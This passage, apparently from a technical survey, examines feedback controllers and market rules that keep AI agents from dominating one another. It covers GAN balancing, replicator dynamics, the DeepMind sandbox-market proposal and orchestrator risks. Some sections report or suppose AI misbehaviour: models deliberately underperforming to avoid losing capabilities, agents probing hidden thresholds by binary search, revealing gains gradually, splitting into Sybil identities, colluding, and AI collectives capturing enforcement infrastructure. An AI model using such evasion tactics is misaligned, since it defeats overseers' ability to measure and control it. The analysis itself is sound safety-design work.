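Copying the leader takes fewer resources, and imitation that closes 5% of the gap every round works like a proportional controller with a gain of 0.05. Copying fails if the follower cannot use what it copies, as with most of the agents in *CATArena*. Slowing the leader works even if the follower cannot learn, but it requires control over the leader.

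### Controllers for adversarial networks

The best-tested controllers of this kind come from generative adversarial networks, which pair a generator that makes images with a discriminator that learns to detect its fakes. The discriminator often gets ahead early in training. *BEGAN* (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017) added a controller to prevent this. Its discriminator compresses and reconstructs each image. The discriminator learns to reconstruct real images accurately and generated ones badly, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator reconstructs well.

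Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ be the average reconstruction errors for real and generated images. The target is a fixed ratio between them, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$. The controller adjusts a weight $w$, between 0 and 1, that sets how hard the discriminator works against the generator:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.001\,(\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}})$$

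The weight starts at zero. It rises when the discriminator reconstructs generated images too well, which means the generator is ahead of the target, and falls when the discriminator is ahead. In the terms used above, this is integral control, because the weight accumulates past errors, although Berthelot and colleagues call it proportional control.

To test the controller, Berthelot and colleagues weakened each network in turn by shrinking either the generator's random input or the discriminator's compressed code from 128 numbers to 16. Training remained stable both times. Image quality fell when the discriminator was the weaker network but hardly changed when the generator was. The controller kept the two in balance but could not make up for the discriminator's lost capacity. Berthelot and colleagues report no matching runs without the controller, so the test does not show how much of the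 stability came from the controller.

With the target $\gamma$ set to 0.3, the generated faces looked too much alike, and at 0.7 they were more varied but had more visible flaws. *Unbalanced GANs* (2020) points out that the rule requires a discriminator that reconstructs images and does not cure mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. The results can therefore be poor even when the ratio of errors is fixed.

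*Adaptive augmentation.* *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) addresses a discriminator that memorises a small set of training images, which makes its feedback to the generator meaningless. The paper's controller distorts the images the discriminator sees, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and applies each distortion with probability $p$.

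To measure memorisation, the controller averages the sign of the discriminator's output over 256 training images, counting +1 for "real" and −1 for "fake". The target is 0.6, which means the discriminator classifies 80% of the training images as real. After every 256 images, the controller raises $p$ by a small fixed step if the average is above the target and lowers it if below. At the suggested step size, $p$ takes about 500,000 images to rise from 0 to 1.

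The table shows the effect on three small collections. The score is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training images | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1,336 faces from works of art | 57.3 | 18.2 |
| 1,944 image crops of breast tissue | 97.7 | 15.7 |
| About 5,000 dogs | 19.4 | 7.4 |

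This score is unreliable for such small collections, but a second measure that Karras and colleagues consider more suitable also improved in all three cases. On a large collection of faces, the controller did better than the best fixed value of $p$, which tended to be too high early in training and too low later. Permanently shrinking the discriminator generally made the results worse and did not prevent memorisation. At least for this pair of networks, restraining the discriminator in response to the gap worked better than weakening it permanently.

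With only 2,000 training images, the controller pushed $p$ almost to 1, although the generator reliably avoids copying the distortions only up to about 0.8. Image quality had begun to decline once $p$ passed about 0.5. *Deceive D* (2021) uses a similar controller but restrains the discriminator differently, by showing it some generated images labelled as real. The probability of doing so rises and falls with the degree of memorisation, because too much deception could weaken the discriminator.

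Training already produces the numbers both controllers use, so taking readings requires almost no extra work and delay is a minor problem. Delay is a larger problem for agents that need hours of testing after each update.

### Recent controllers for learning agents

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies feedback to a language model that learns two roles, answering questions and writing the rubrics (lists of grading criteria) that a frozen judge uses to score the answers. As the answers improve, the rubrics no longer distinguish between them, a form of disengagement.

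RACE trains the model to answer until too many groups of answers receive scores that are high and nearly equal. It then trains the model to write rubrics until improvement levels off. A controller adjusts the thresholds for both switches, aiming for answering phases of 25 steps and rubric-writing phases of 12. For instance, if recent answering phases have lasted longer than 25 steps, it lowers the threshold for ending them so that the next switch comes sooner.

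| When the model switches roles | Average on eight benchmarks | Rubrics' score on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed number of steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| After a random number of steps | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| At fixed thresholds | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| At controlled thresholds | 73.0 | 49.2 |

RewardBench2 tests how well the rubrics help the judge identify the better answer. Roughly half of the gain over the fixed schedule comes from responding to the state of training, and the rest comes from adjusting the thresholds. Chen and colleagues used one model size and one judge during training. Both roles also share the same model, so neither can improve faster than the other the way separate agents could.

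In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) control two populations that evolve against each other. They score each individual partly against a saved "marker" opponent and partly against current opponents. A controller adjusts the score that individuals must reach against the marker before current opponents can count for more. In rock-paper-scissors, this brought the populations close to an equal mixture of moves, whereas populations evolved by the same method without the marker drifted away from it. In two coordination games, however, the method without the marker did as well or slightly better.

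Neither system measures how far one learner leads the other or adjusts their relative speeds directly. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a controller that keeps three or more separately trained AI agents within set bounds of one another.

### Keeping two microbes together

Biologists have solved a closer version of the problem by balancing two strains of microbes in a shared bioreactor (a vessel for growing cells). The faster-growing strain usually crowds out the other, but a controller can prevent this by measuring the mix and changing the growing conditions. *Cybergenetic control of microbial community composition*, a review, describes a 2021 experiment with two strains of *E. coli*, each unable to make a different amino acid. The controller estimated the mix from the strains' fluorescence and adjusted the supply of amino acids. Using proportional control alone, it kept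 the strains at a set ratio for more than 25 hours.

*Dynamic cybergenetic control of bacterial co-culture composition via optogenetic feedback* describes a system that used light to favour one of two strains. It could bring the mix to any chosen ratio and hold it there for up to 40 hours, or about 80 generations. The ratio swung slightly around the target, and the researchers' model suggests that more frequent measurements would reduce these swings, which is consistent with the delay limit. After 40 hours the mix drifted towards one strain despite the controller, probably because mutants had evolved that it could not control.

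Lee, Morlock and colleagues (2025), in *Directing microbial co-culture composition using cybernetic control*, kept *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas putida* together for seven days, or about 250 generations. The two species grow best at different temperatures, so the controller could favour either one by warming or cooling the culture. It estimated the proportion of each species by combining several noisy measurements with a model of the culture, and used proportional and integral control. The experiment ended before the cells could adapt to escape the controller, so it does not show how long the balance would have lasted.

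Temperature worked as a control because it affected the two species differently. The choice of tasks might work the same way for AI agents. A controller could give a group more of the tasks from which the slower agent learns best, without capping any agent's updates. The drift after 80 generations suggests that any such scheme could fail, since the agents also evolve and may find ways around it.

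### When a population's shares settle

In a larger population, the controller may regulate each type's share by changing payoffs. Such feedback can cause dominance as well as prevent it. In *On Adaptive-Gain Control of Replicator Dynamics in Population Games*, Zino, Ye and colleagues (2023) add an adjustable bonus to the two-type replicator equation. In one of their cases, whichever type starts above a certain share would normally take over. They give the type they want to favour a bonus that grows while that type is rare and fades once it is common. They prove that this type always takes over if it is present at the start, even if the controller does not know the exact payoffs.

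To hold a mixture instead, the controller could reduce a type's payoff as its share rises. In the first replicator example, defectors had a steady advantage of 0.3. With a handicap of $c$ times the distance from a target share $x^*$, the equation becomes

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,[\,0.3 - c\,(x - x^*)\,]$$

The share settles at $x^* + 0.3/c$, which is 60% for a target of 50% and $c = 3$. As with two agents, the controller misses its target by an amount that depends on the gain.

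Some populations settle without a controller. Arcak and Martins (2020), in *Dissipativity Tools for Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Population Games*, study when this happens, using a generalisation of an idea called passivity. A passive system can store energy and release it, but it never gives out more than it has taken in. If two passive systems drive each other, their oscillations cannot keep growing. Arcak and Martins treat the payoffs and the rule for switching between types as two such systems, which they can check separately. In the basic case, the payoffs pass if, for any two mixtures $x$ and $y$,

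$$(F(x) - F(y))^{\top}(x - y) \le 0$$

where $F(x)$ lists the payoff of each type. In other words, the types that gain share must, on balance, lose payoff relative to the others. In the earlier example in which A earns $3-2x$ and B earns $1+x$, raising A's share by $\Delta$ makes the expression equal to $-3\Delta^2$, so the payoffs pass. If A earned $x$ and B earned $1-x$, as in a market where more work makes an agent better, it would equal $+2\Delta^2$ and they would fail.

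When the payoffs pass the test and individuals switch only to types that earn more, the shares settle at an equilibrium, though not necessarily a balanced one. Arcak and Martins also cite a case in which smoothing short-term fluctuations in payoffs made a stable population unstable. A rating that averages many past results does similar smoothing, so it could cause the same problem.

Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, show that stability depends on how agents process payoffs. They add a filter to the replicator equation so that agents respond to both the running total of payoffs and a filtered version of them. For any filter that is not passive, they can construct a three-type game that meets a strict version of the condition above but in which the mix of types moves away from equilibrium. Their example filter responds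 to rapid changes more than a quarter of a cycle late. It does not destabilize games of this kind with only two types, so a test on two types could miss the problem.

Abdelraouf and colleagues also prove that no stable filter of this kind can hold a population at a mixture where a small lead reinforces itself, as in the market where more work makes an agent better. A different rule can stabilise a mixture in any game whose payoffs change smoothly, but the mixture is generally only an approximate equilibrium, so some agents keep choosing types that earn slightly less than the best available.

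### Alternating between two stable rules

A controller may have to change its rule as it runs, for example when a different agent takes the lead or when the controller moves from braking to helping. Switched-systems theory, which studies such changes, shows that alternating between two rules can make a system unstable even if each rule is stable alone.

Suppose the leader is ahead by $x$ in log ability and by $y$ in log training data. Each rule closes 20% of each gap every round but leaves the leader one way to extend its lead.

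- Rule A distributes new data by quota and lets agents train freely. Half of the data gap therefore adds to the ability gap: $x$ becomes $0.8x + 0.5y$, and $y$ becomes $0.8y$.
- Rule B limits training and distributes data by ability. Half of the ability gap therefore adds to the data gap: $x$ becomes $0.8x$, and $y$ becomes $0.8y + 0.5x$.

Both gaps start at 0.1.

| Rule used for 20 rounds | Ability gap | Data gap |
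|---|---|---|
| A every round | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| B every round | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| A and B in turn | 0.45 | 0.61 |

If the controller uses either rule alone, one gap grows for a few rounds and then both shrink towards zero. When it alternates between the rules, the data gap widens the ability gap in one round and the ability gap widens the data gap in the next, so both gaps grow by about 18% every two rounds.

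One safeguard is to find a single measure of imbalance that falls every round under both rules, because then no order of switching can make it grow. Another is to keep each rule in place long enough for any early growth in imbalance to die away. In this example, alternating between the rules becomes stable if the controller keeps each one for at least seven rounds.

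## Rules and payments that discourage dominance

A controller for AI agents has to allow for how the agents react to being measured. If it slows every agent that scores above 80% on a test, an agent that could score 90% can avoid being slowed by scoring 79%. Mechanism design accounts for such reactions from the start by assuming that each agent will do whatever benefits it most under the rules. The designer then looks for rules under which this behaviour also keeps the population in balance. An agent can react to a rule without understanding it, because its operator may work out how to avoid a penalty, or training may reinforce behaviour that happens to avoid one.

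### When hiding ability pays

Let $\theta$ be an agent's true ability, $r$ the ability it displays, and $U(r, \theta)$ what it gains under the rules. The rules are incentive-compatible if the agent can never gain by misrepresenting itself:

$$U(\theta, \theta) \ge U(r, \theta) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ the agent could display}$$

In the strict version, this holds whatever the other agents do, while in a weaker version it holds on average, given what the agent expects them to do.

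The standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth 10 to agent A, and agent B bids 7. If A bids 10, it wins and pays 7. If A bid 8, it would still pay 7, and if it bid 6, it would lose an hour it could have had for less than its value. A therefore has no reason to bid anything other than what the hour is worth to it.

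An agent can fail a test of ability on purpose, but it usually cannot solve problems beyond its ability. So if its gain depends only on the ability it shows, the rules are incentive-compatible (they give it no reason to underperform) exactly when showing more ability never reduces its gain. The table compares two limits in a market that otherwise gives an agent one task per point of measured ability.

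| Measured ability | Tasks if the number is capped at 70 | Tasks if agents above 70 get only 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 70 | 50 |
| 90 | 70 | 50 |

Under the second limit, an agent with an ability of 90 gains 20 tasks by pretending its ability is 70. Under the first, it gains nothing by pretending or by improving beyond 70. A designer can therefore stop rewarding the leader for further progress, but leaving it worse off than a weaker agent gives it a reason to hide its ability. Slowing the leader's improvement in proportion to its measured lead creates the same problem if its owner cares about its future ability.

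### The DeepMind proposal

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025 and later revised, proposes the fullest set of rules. Tomašev and colleagues envisage agents trading in a sandbox, a digital market whose connections to the outside world are monitored and restricted. Several of the rules for this market concern dominance.

| Measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
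| Capability cap | An agent monopolises computing resources, creates new agents quickly or suddenly does much better on benchmark tasks | Quarantine and strict resource quotas |
| Circuit breaker | Transactions speed up sharply, one group monopolises resources or new tools appear unusually fast | Higher transaction costs or rate limits, up to a pause of all non-essential activity |
| Charge on harm | An agent's actions impose costs on others | A fee that reflects those costs |
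| Anti-monopoly measure | An agent, orchestrator, owner or group gathers outsized power or computing resources | Extra checks and taxes |

After a circuit breaker stops the market, full activity resumes only once overseers have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The capability caps would include permanent firewalls that divide the market, so that an agent that runs code could reach an agent that holds data only through a monitored gateway. In an emergency, the caps would also allow overseers to disable tools that let agents modify themselves.

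Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the charge on harm with a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The market would compare each new entry with the existing ones, and charge a high fee for one that is 95% redundant and a low fee for one that is new and verifiable. They acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so setting the fee would require estimating what information is worth in each setting.

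A charge is more flexible than a cap, because an agent can exceed the usual level when the work is worth the fee. The proposal gives no formula for taxing accumulated power, but a simple option is to charge each agent the square of its share $s$. If all the work in the market is worth 1 unit, an agent then keeps

$$s - s^2$$

The agent's income is greatest at $s = 0.5$, where it keeps 0.25. It has no reason to take more than half of the work, because that would lower its income.

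*Hidden thresholds.* Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any threshold they know about, for example by slowing their transactions to avoid tripping a circuit breaker. They therefore recommend hiding the conditions that trigger an intervention and changing them over time, as financial auditors do.

Changing the thresholds is as important as hiding them. An agent could find a fixed threshold between 0 and 100 to within one point in seven trials by testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. Quarantine penalizes each failed trial, but a group of agents could divide the trials and share the findings. An agent can also evade some rules without knowing the exact threshold. If the market reacts to sudden jumps in success, an agent that has improved by 20 percentage points can reveal the gain two points at a time. Secrecy also makes planning harder for honest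 agents, which cannot tell how much growth is acceptable.

Tomašev and colleagues report no test of these measures and do not say where to set the thresholds. Their proposal relies on layers of defence whose failures are largely uncorrelated, but an agent that can hide its ability might defeat several layers at once, because the caps, the market-entry tests and the monitoring all depend on measured behaviour.

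### Equal budgets and auctions

A market can give everyone the same starting resources instead of penalising a leader. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests granting each user an equal amount of a virtual currency. The users' agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed a similar auction as a model of fair distribution.

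The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if it passes the envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets make this likely. If two users each have 100 credits and face the same prices, each could have bought what the other bought, so neither has reason to envy the other, even if their needs lead one to buy mostly computing power and the other mostly data.

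This reasoning assumes that the agents bid equally well. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Equal budgets thus limit the advantage of wealth but not of skill. If A gains 3% in ability from a unit of computing power and B gains 1%, A still improves faster when both have the same amount.

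Winnings could also make the budgets unequal by the second auction. The proposal mentions releasing fresh credits periodically. If old credits also expired, no agent could build up a reserve and outbid the rest, but none could save for a large project either. People who have no agent, or do not want one to bid for them, would need another form of representation.

### Making copies share their rewards

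Evolutionary computing has used a rule against crowding for decades. Goldberg and Richardson introduced fitness sharing in 1987, according to *An Evolutionary Algorithm with Advanced Goal and Priority Specification for Multi-objective Optimization* (2011). Under this rule, similar members of a population divide their fitness among themselves. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) gives the usual formula:

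$$F'(i) = \frac{F(i)}{\sum_j \text{sh}(d_{ij})}, \qquad \text{sh}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - (d/\sigma)^{\alpha} & \text{if } d \le \sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $F(i)$ is the original fitness of member $i$, $d_{ij}$ is its distance from member $j$, and $\sigma$ is the distance beyond which members no longer share fitness. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly sharing fades with distance. The sum includes the member itself, which contributes 1, so a member with no others within $\sigma$ keeps its full fitness.

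In a population of four identical type A agents, each with a fitness of 10, and one very different type B agent with a fitness of 6, A would take over without sharing. With sharing, A's fitness is divided among the four agents, so each has $10/4 = 2.5$, while B keeps 6 and reproduces faster. The two types reproduce equally fast when their numbers are in the ratio 10 to 6. In a population of 16, that means ten A and six B, each with a shared fitness of 1.

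Fitness sharing therefore makes a type's share of the population proportional to its fitness, instead of letting the fittest type take over. According to *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015), it can prevent one type from dominating a population. It does not guarantee any particular limit on a type's share. If A's fitness rose to 60, A would make up 91% of the population. Fitness sharing also would not penalize a single agent that does most of the work without making copies of itself.

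The result also depends on how the designer measures distance. If every pair of the four A agents were half of $\sigma$ apart, each agent would have a shared fitness of 4 (with $\alpha = 1$). If every pair were more than $\sigma$ apart, each agent would keep its full fitness of 10. *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* warns that the sharing function needs careful adjustment for this reason. For AI agents, comparing results on a common set of tasks would be safer than comparing prompts, which an agent could reword without changing what it does.

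### Keeping a place for every species

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2019, first released in 2018), Leibo, Perolat and colleagues combined a fixed quota with a softer rule. They trained several "species" of agent, each with its own neural network, on a set of islands, each a separate copy of a game. If a species earned more on one island than on others, more of its members played there in later rounds.

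Let $\mu(i)$ be the fraction of a species on island $i$ and $\phi_i$ its average reward there. The training adjusts these fractions to increase

$$\sum_i \mu(i)\,[\,\phi_i - \eta \log \mu(i)\,]$$

The second part is an entropy term that rewards spreading out, and $\eta$ sets its strength. If the rewards stayed fixed, the fractions would settle in proportion to $e^{\phi_i/\eta}$. With rewards of 2 and 1 on two islands, 97% of the species would settle on the better island at $\eta = 0.3$, and 66% at $\eta = 1.5$. Some members always remain on the worse island, so the species keeps learning about it.

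The entropy term spreads each species over the islands, but a separate rule protects the species from one another by fixing the total number of members in each. In one experiment, four species had 240 members each, so none could exceed a quarter of the whole population, however well it did. A species could still dominate a single island.

That experiment used a game in which agents eat two kinds of shrub. An agent earns more by repeatedly eating the same kind, and each kind grows better when other agents clear away its competitor. Four species earned more, both in total and per member, than a single species with 960 members. In one version, a specialist in the rarer shrub could earn up to 250 per shrub and a specialist in the common one up to 8. Each did better when the other was present, so keeping the less successful type can benefit the more successful one. Leibo and colleagues did not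 test the entropy term by itself, so the results do not show how much it contributed.

### Taxes that a program learns

*The AI Economist* (2020) let the rule adapt as well. In its simulated economy, a planner sets income tax rates and learns from the results, while the agents learn to earn as much as possible after tax. The planner tries to improve the trade-off between equality and productivity, which can be measured by multiplying the two. If output is 100 and equality is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 50. A tax that cuts output to 90 but raises equality to 0.6 scores 54, so the planner would prefer it.

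The learned taxes improved the trade-off by 16% over the alternatives tested, which included a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The learned taxes had a higher top rate and larger subsidies for low incomes. The agents learned to game the taxes, but the planner was learning at the same time, and its taxes still did well. With human participants, the trade-off was only similar to that under the Saez formula, but another measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes improved.

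A later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), tested the method on one-step economies simple enough to solve exactly, and the planner found the tax that is optimal in theory. For a more complex economy with four agents, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the planner beat the Saez formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on equality times productivity. According to the survey, the ranking depends on the chosen measure and on agents responding only in the ways the simulation includes.

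That second condition matters for a market of AI agents, where an agent might register under several names or move its income to an ally. Training the tax against learning agents exposes loopholes only if the simulation lets the agents use them. Redistributing income also leaves the division of work unchanged, so a heavily taxed agent could still do 90% of the tasks and make most of the decisions.

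### Sharing experience

Making agents share what they learn can also narrow the gap. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents that rewrite their own software. In each round, the system picks two parent agents and gives both the pair's combined record of code changes, failed tasks and results. Each parent then produces a revised version of itself. In the comparison system, each agent learns only from its own ancestors.

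The system picks parents using a score, which is each agent's performance multiplied by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the tasks an agent solves differ from those that similar agents solve. An agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20, ahead of one with 60% and 0.09, which scores 0.18. Like fitness sharing, this favours a somewhat weaker agent if it is different enough.

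| Success rate on SWE-bench Verified | Separate evolution | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Third-best agent | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Fifth-best agent | 45.0% | 58.3% |

Sharing improved the whole group, and the fifth-best agent with sharing beat the best agent from separate evolution. But sharing did not narrow the gap between first and fifth, which was 11.7 percentage points with separate evolution and 12.7 with sharing. The one-point difference means little, because only the top two agents took the full benchmark and the others took at most 60 tasks.

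Sharing was better at helping an agent that had fallen far behind. Weng and colleagues put a bug into one agent's software and paired that agent with a healthy one. Over five trials, the damaged agent took an average of 1.4 rounds to repair itself, compared with 5 when it evolved alone.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCHAMBER*, argue against sharing all information with every agent, because agents with the same memories lose the specialised skills that make a team useful. Their system starts with 20 identical agents. When a team of three fails or disagrees, its members discuss what went wrong and write down lessons. The system passes each lesson only to agents that perform below the median on that type of task, so they can catch up while the others keep their own approach.

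The system also fills its three places with the best agent for the task, an agent that complements it, and a "scout". It favours agents with little experience of that type of task when choosing the scout. If it always chose the three strongest agents, they would gain all the experience. An orchestrator could use this rule to limit dominance without slowing any agent's updates.

On a set of hard mathematics problems, *EVOCHAMBER* scored 63.9%, compared with 48.4% for MemCollab, a system that shares the same memory with every agent. With a stronger model, its lead fell from 15.5 points to 3.2. The two systems also differ in how they form teams and in whether they add or remove agents, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of selective sharing. Without any sharing of lessons, *EVOCHAMBER*'s score on another set of tasks fell from 87.1% to 76.3%. This shows that sharing helps, but not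 that selective sharing is better than sharing every lesson with all agents.

The objection also applies less to *Group-Evolving Agents*, where only two agents share at a time and each applies the lessons to its own code. The question is still open because neither paper compares selective with general sharing in the same system.

*EVOCHAMBER* also shows why a monitor should track more than which agent leads. In three runs, the most frequent leader led only 14% to 26% of the main group of mathematics problems. But in a run that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, three agents wrote 72 of the 93 lessons, so influence over what the others learned was concentrated even though work was spread fairly widely. The system added to this concentration by periodically copying its best performers.

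In both experiments, one developer ran all the agents. If competing companies owned the agents, a rule that forced the leader to share its discoveries would reduce its reward for making them. The leader could also technically comply by sharing minor lessons while withholding important ones.

### Posing as several agents

A tax on the square of an agent's share fails if the agent can pretend to be several. An agent with 60% of the work owes $0.6^2 = 0.36$ units. If it registers as three agents with 20% each, it owes

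$$3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$$

If an agent splits its work equally among $n$ identities, its bill falls from $s^2$ to $s^2/n$. With just two identities, the agent keeps $s - s^2/2$, which is greatest when it does all the work, so it no longer has an incentive to stop at half of the market.

No clever choice of formula avoids this. Let $T(s)$ be the tax on a share $s$. If splitting into $n$ equal parts must never lower the bill, then $n\,T(s/n) \ge T(s)$, and dividing both sides by $s$ gives

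$$\frac{T(s)}{s} \le \frac{T(s/n)}{s/n}$$

If a large agent can split its work among several identities, it need pay no more tax per unit of work than an agent half or a third its size. A tax that charges large agents a higher rate therefore works only if the market can detect which identities belong to the same agent.

Charging a fee for each identity could deter agents from splitting, but it would hurt small agents most. An agent with a 60% share saves 0.18 units by splitting in two, so the fee would have to be at least that much. A newcomer with 5% of the work earns only 0.05 units, which wouldn't cover the fee.

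Splitting also defeats equal budgets, since an agent that poses as five users receives five budgets. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. Some systems have people vouch for one another, and others scan people's irises. These checks exclude people who cannot or will not take part, and do not stop someone from renting out a verified identity.

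The DeepMind proposal would link every company-owned agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner through its cryptographic identity. The market could then tax the owner's total share. This tax would apply to the combined share of the three agents above if they had one owner, but not if the leader passed a third of its work to each of two independent allies. The group would still save 0.24 units, which gives the allies a reason to cooperate.

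Detecting such collusion is harder than checking names. Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transaction records for circular payments or suspiciously similar prices. They also warn that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. Three allies with equal shares would have an $H$ of 0.33 and look perfectly balanced, even if two of them always followed the third.

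### Losing on purpose

A rule that helps the weakest agent also rewards failure. Some sports leagues, for example, let the worst teams choose first among new players. *Losing to Win* (Taylor and Trogdon, 2002) compared three seasons of the National Basketball Association. In the two seasons when a worse record improved a team's chances of an early pick, teams that could no longer reach the play-offs lost more often than their quality would predict. This did not happen in the season when the league gave every team outside the play-offs an equal chance in the lottery for picks. The equal lottery removed the reward for losing, but it also gave the worst teams less help.

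Language models can also underperform on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) let models find a document stating that they would lose their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. Several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately gave wrong answers. A published capability cap puts agents in much the same situation.

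Help for trailing agents can also discourage them from improving. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 credits for each point of its ability and receives a subsidy of 1 credit for each point by which it trails the leader. If it improves by 10 points, it earns 8 more credits but loses 10 in subsidy, which leaves it 2 credits worse off. With a subsidy of half a credit per point, the same improvement would leave it 3 credits better off, but the agent would receive half as much help at any given gap. Paying agents for improving instead of for being behind avoids this problem, but an agent can then gain by deliberately scoring badly on its first test.

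### Audits and random tests

Audits deter evasion only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If an audit checks one agent in ten and detects splitting half the time, it catches one cheat in twenty. To deter the agent that saves 0.24 units by splitting, the penalty would have to be at least

$$\frac{0.24}{0.1 \times 0.5} = 4.8$$

This is eight times what the agent earns from 60% of the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-risk tasks and forfeit it if they behave maliciously or negligently. A bond large enough to deter splitting would keep out most small agents. More frequent audits would allow a smaller bond but cost more to run, and an honest agent would lose its deposit whenever it was falsely accused.

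Random tests make it harder to hide ability, because an agent that cannot tell a test from ordinary work can underperform on the test only by also doing some of its paid work badly. The tests must closely resemble real tasks, and there must be enough of them. A monitor would need about 200 open tests and 200 hidden ones to detect a 10-point difference between an agent's success rates on the two, using a threshold of two standard errors. This is expensive for long tasks. Weng and colleagues estimate that a full run of their experiment on SWE-bench cost about $13,000, most of it for evaluation.

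Agents might also leave a market that charges for these checks. In the DeepMind proposal, Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so it loses customers to less careful agents. They suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, along with international rules that set standards in every market. Certificates may work less well for balance than for safety, because a customer benefits directly from a safe agent but gains little by choosing one that has agreed to limit its own share.

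## The orchestrator as a single point of control

Most of the controllers and market rules described so far need something to measure the agents and restrain those that pull ahead. If one component does both, it is a single point of control, and its failure, capture or bias determines what happens to the whole system. In a team of AI agents this component is often the orchestrator, because it already assigns the work and sees the results.

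### How balancing could create dominance

The argument that balancing can create a new dominant party has three premises: balancing requires measurement and enforcement, both are easiest to do from one place, and whoever does them can favour any agent, deprive it of resources or stop it.

Suppose an orchestrator gives each of five agents 20% of the tasks and does none itself. The population is balanced by task share, but the orchestrator could give every task to one agent tomorrow.

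Balancing does not always need an enforcer. Some populations settle into a mixture by themselves if the payoffs are favourable, and willing agents can restrain themselves by following WoLF. But if the leading agent's owner profits from the lead, someone else has to detect the lead and be able to limit it. The limit can be a fixed rule that leaves the enforcer little discretion, as with the fixed species sizes in Leibo and colleagues' experiment.

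A central orchestrator simplifies communication. If every agent reports to one hub, 50 agents need 50 channels, while a network that connects every pair needs 1,225. In small teams the saving may disappear. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of organising up to four agents. Compared with a single agent, teams with an orchestrator used about 3.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and teams whose members talked directly to each other used about 3.6 times as many. Enforcement is harder to spread across agents than measurement, because an agent can test a rival but usually cannot cut off the rival's computing power the way the company supplying it can.

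An orchestrator's power over agents depends on what they can do without it. In a team run by one company, an agent that the orchestrator passes over gets no work. In a market where the orchestrator handles 30% of the tasks and customers hire agents directly for the rest, it can withhold only that 30%. An orchestrator meant to keep the agents in balance may therefore come to dominate them, but this is not inevitable. The danger is greatest when the same component tests the agents, assigns their work and decides which of them receive updates.

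### Breakdown, bottleneck and capture

A single point of control can break down, slow the other agents, fall under someone's control, or concentrate the work as a side effect of its own objective.

The harm a breakdown does depends on what the component was doing. The earlier controller held the leader at about 1.5 times the follower's ability. If it fails and stops slowing the leader, the leader reaches 2.2 times the follower's ability after 20 rounds. If its last correction stays in place, the gap doesn't change until the agents' natural speeds do. The population can therefore manage without the controller for a while. If an orchestrator that also assigns the work fails, everything stops at once, which is a reason to keep balancing separate from assigning work.

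A *bottleneck* forms when the agents produce results faster than the orchestrator can check them. Suppose the orchestrator needs two minutes per result, or 30 an hour, and ten agents each finish four results an hour. The queue grows by ten results an hour, and after ten hours a new result waits more than three hours. Adding agents only makes the queue grow faster. A controller that relies on these results must act on older readings, and the delay limit forces it to make weaker corrections.

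*Capture* means that someone gains control of the component and uses it for their own ends. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing their market rules requires some central infrastructure, which creates a critical vulnerability. They say powerful people or a collective of AI agents could capture it, then disable or bypass the safeguards or turn them against others. For example, a quota designed to restrain a dominant agent would restrain its rivals just as well.

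The measures against monopoly that Tomašev and colleagues propose also apply to orchestrators, but someone has to enforce those measures too. The researchers call for social and technical safeguards that keep the governors "accountable and incorruptible", but leave the design of these safeguards open. Capture may not require a takeover, because a company that runs the orchestrator and also sells one of the agents has a reason to favour its own product from the start.

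### When the objective concentrates the work

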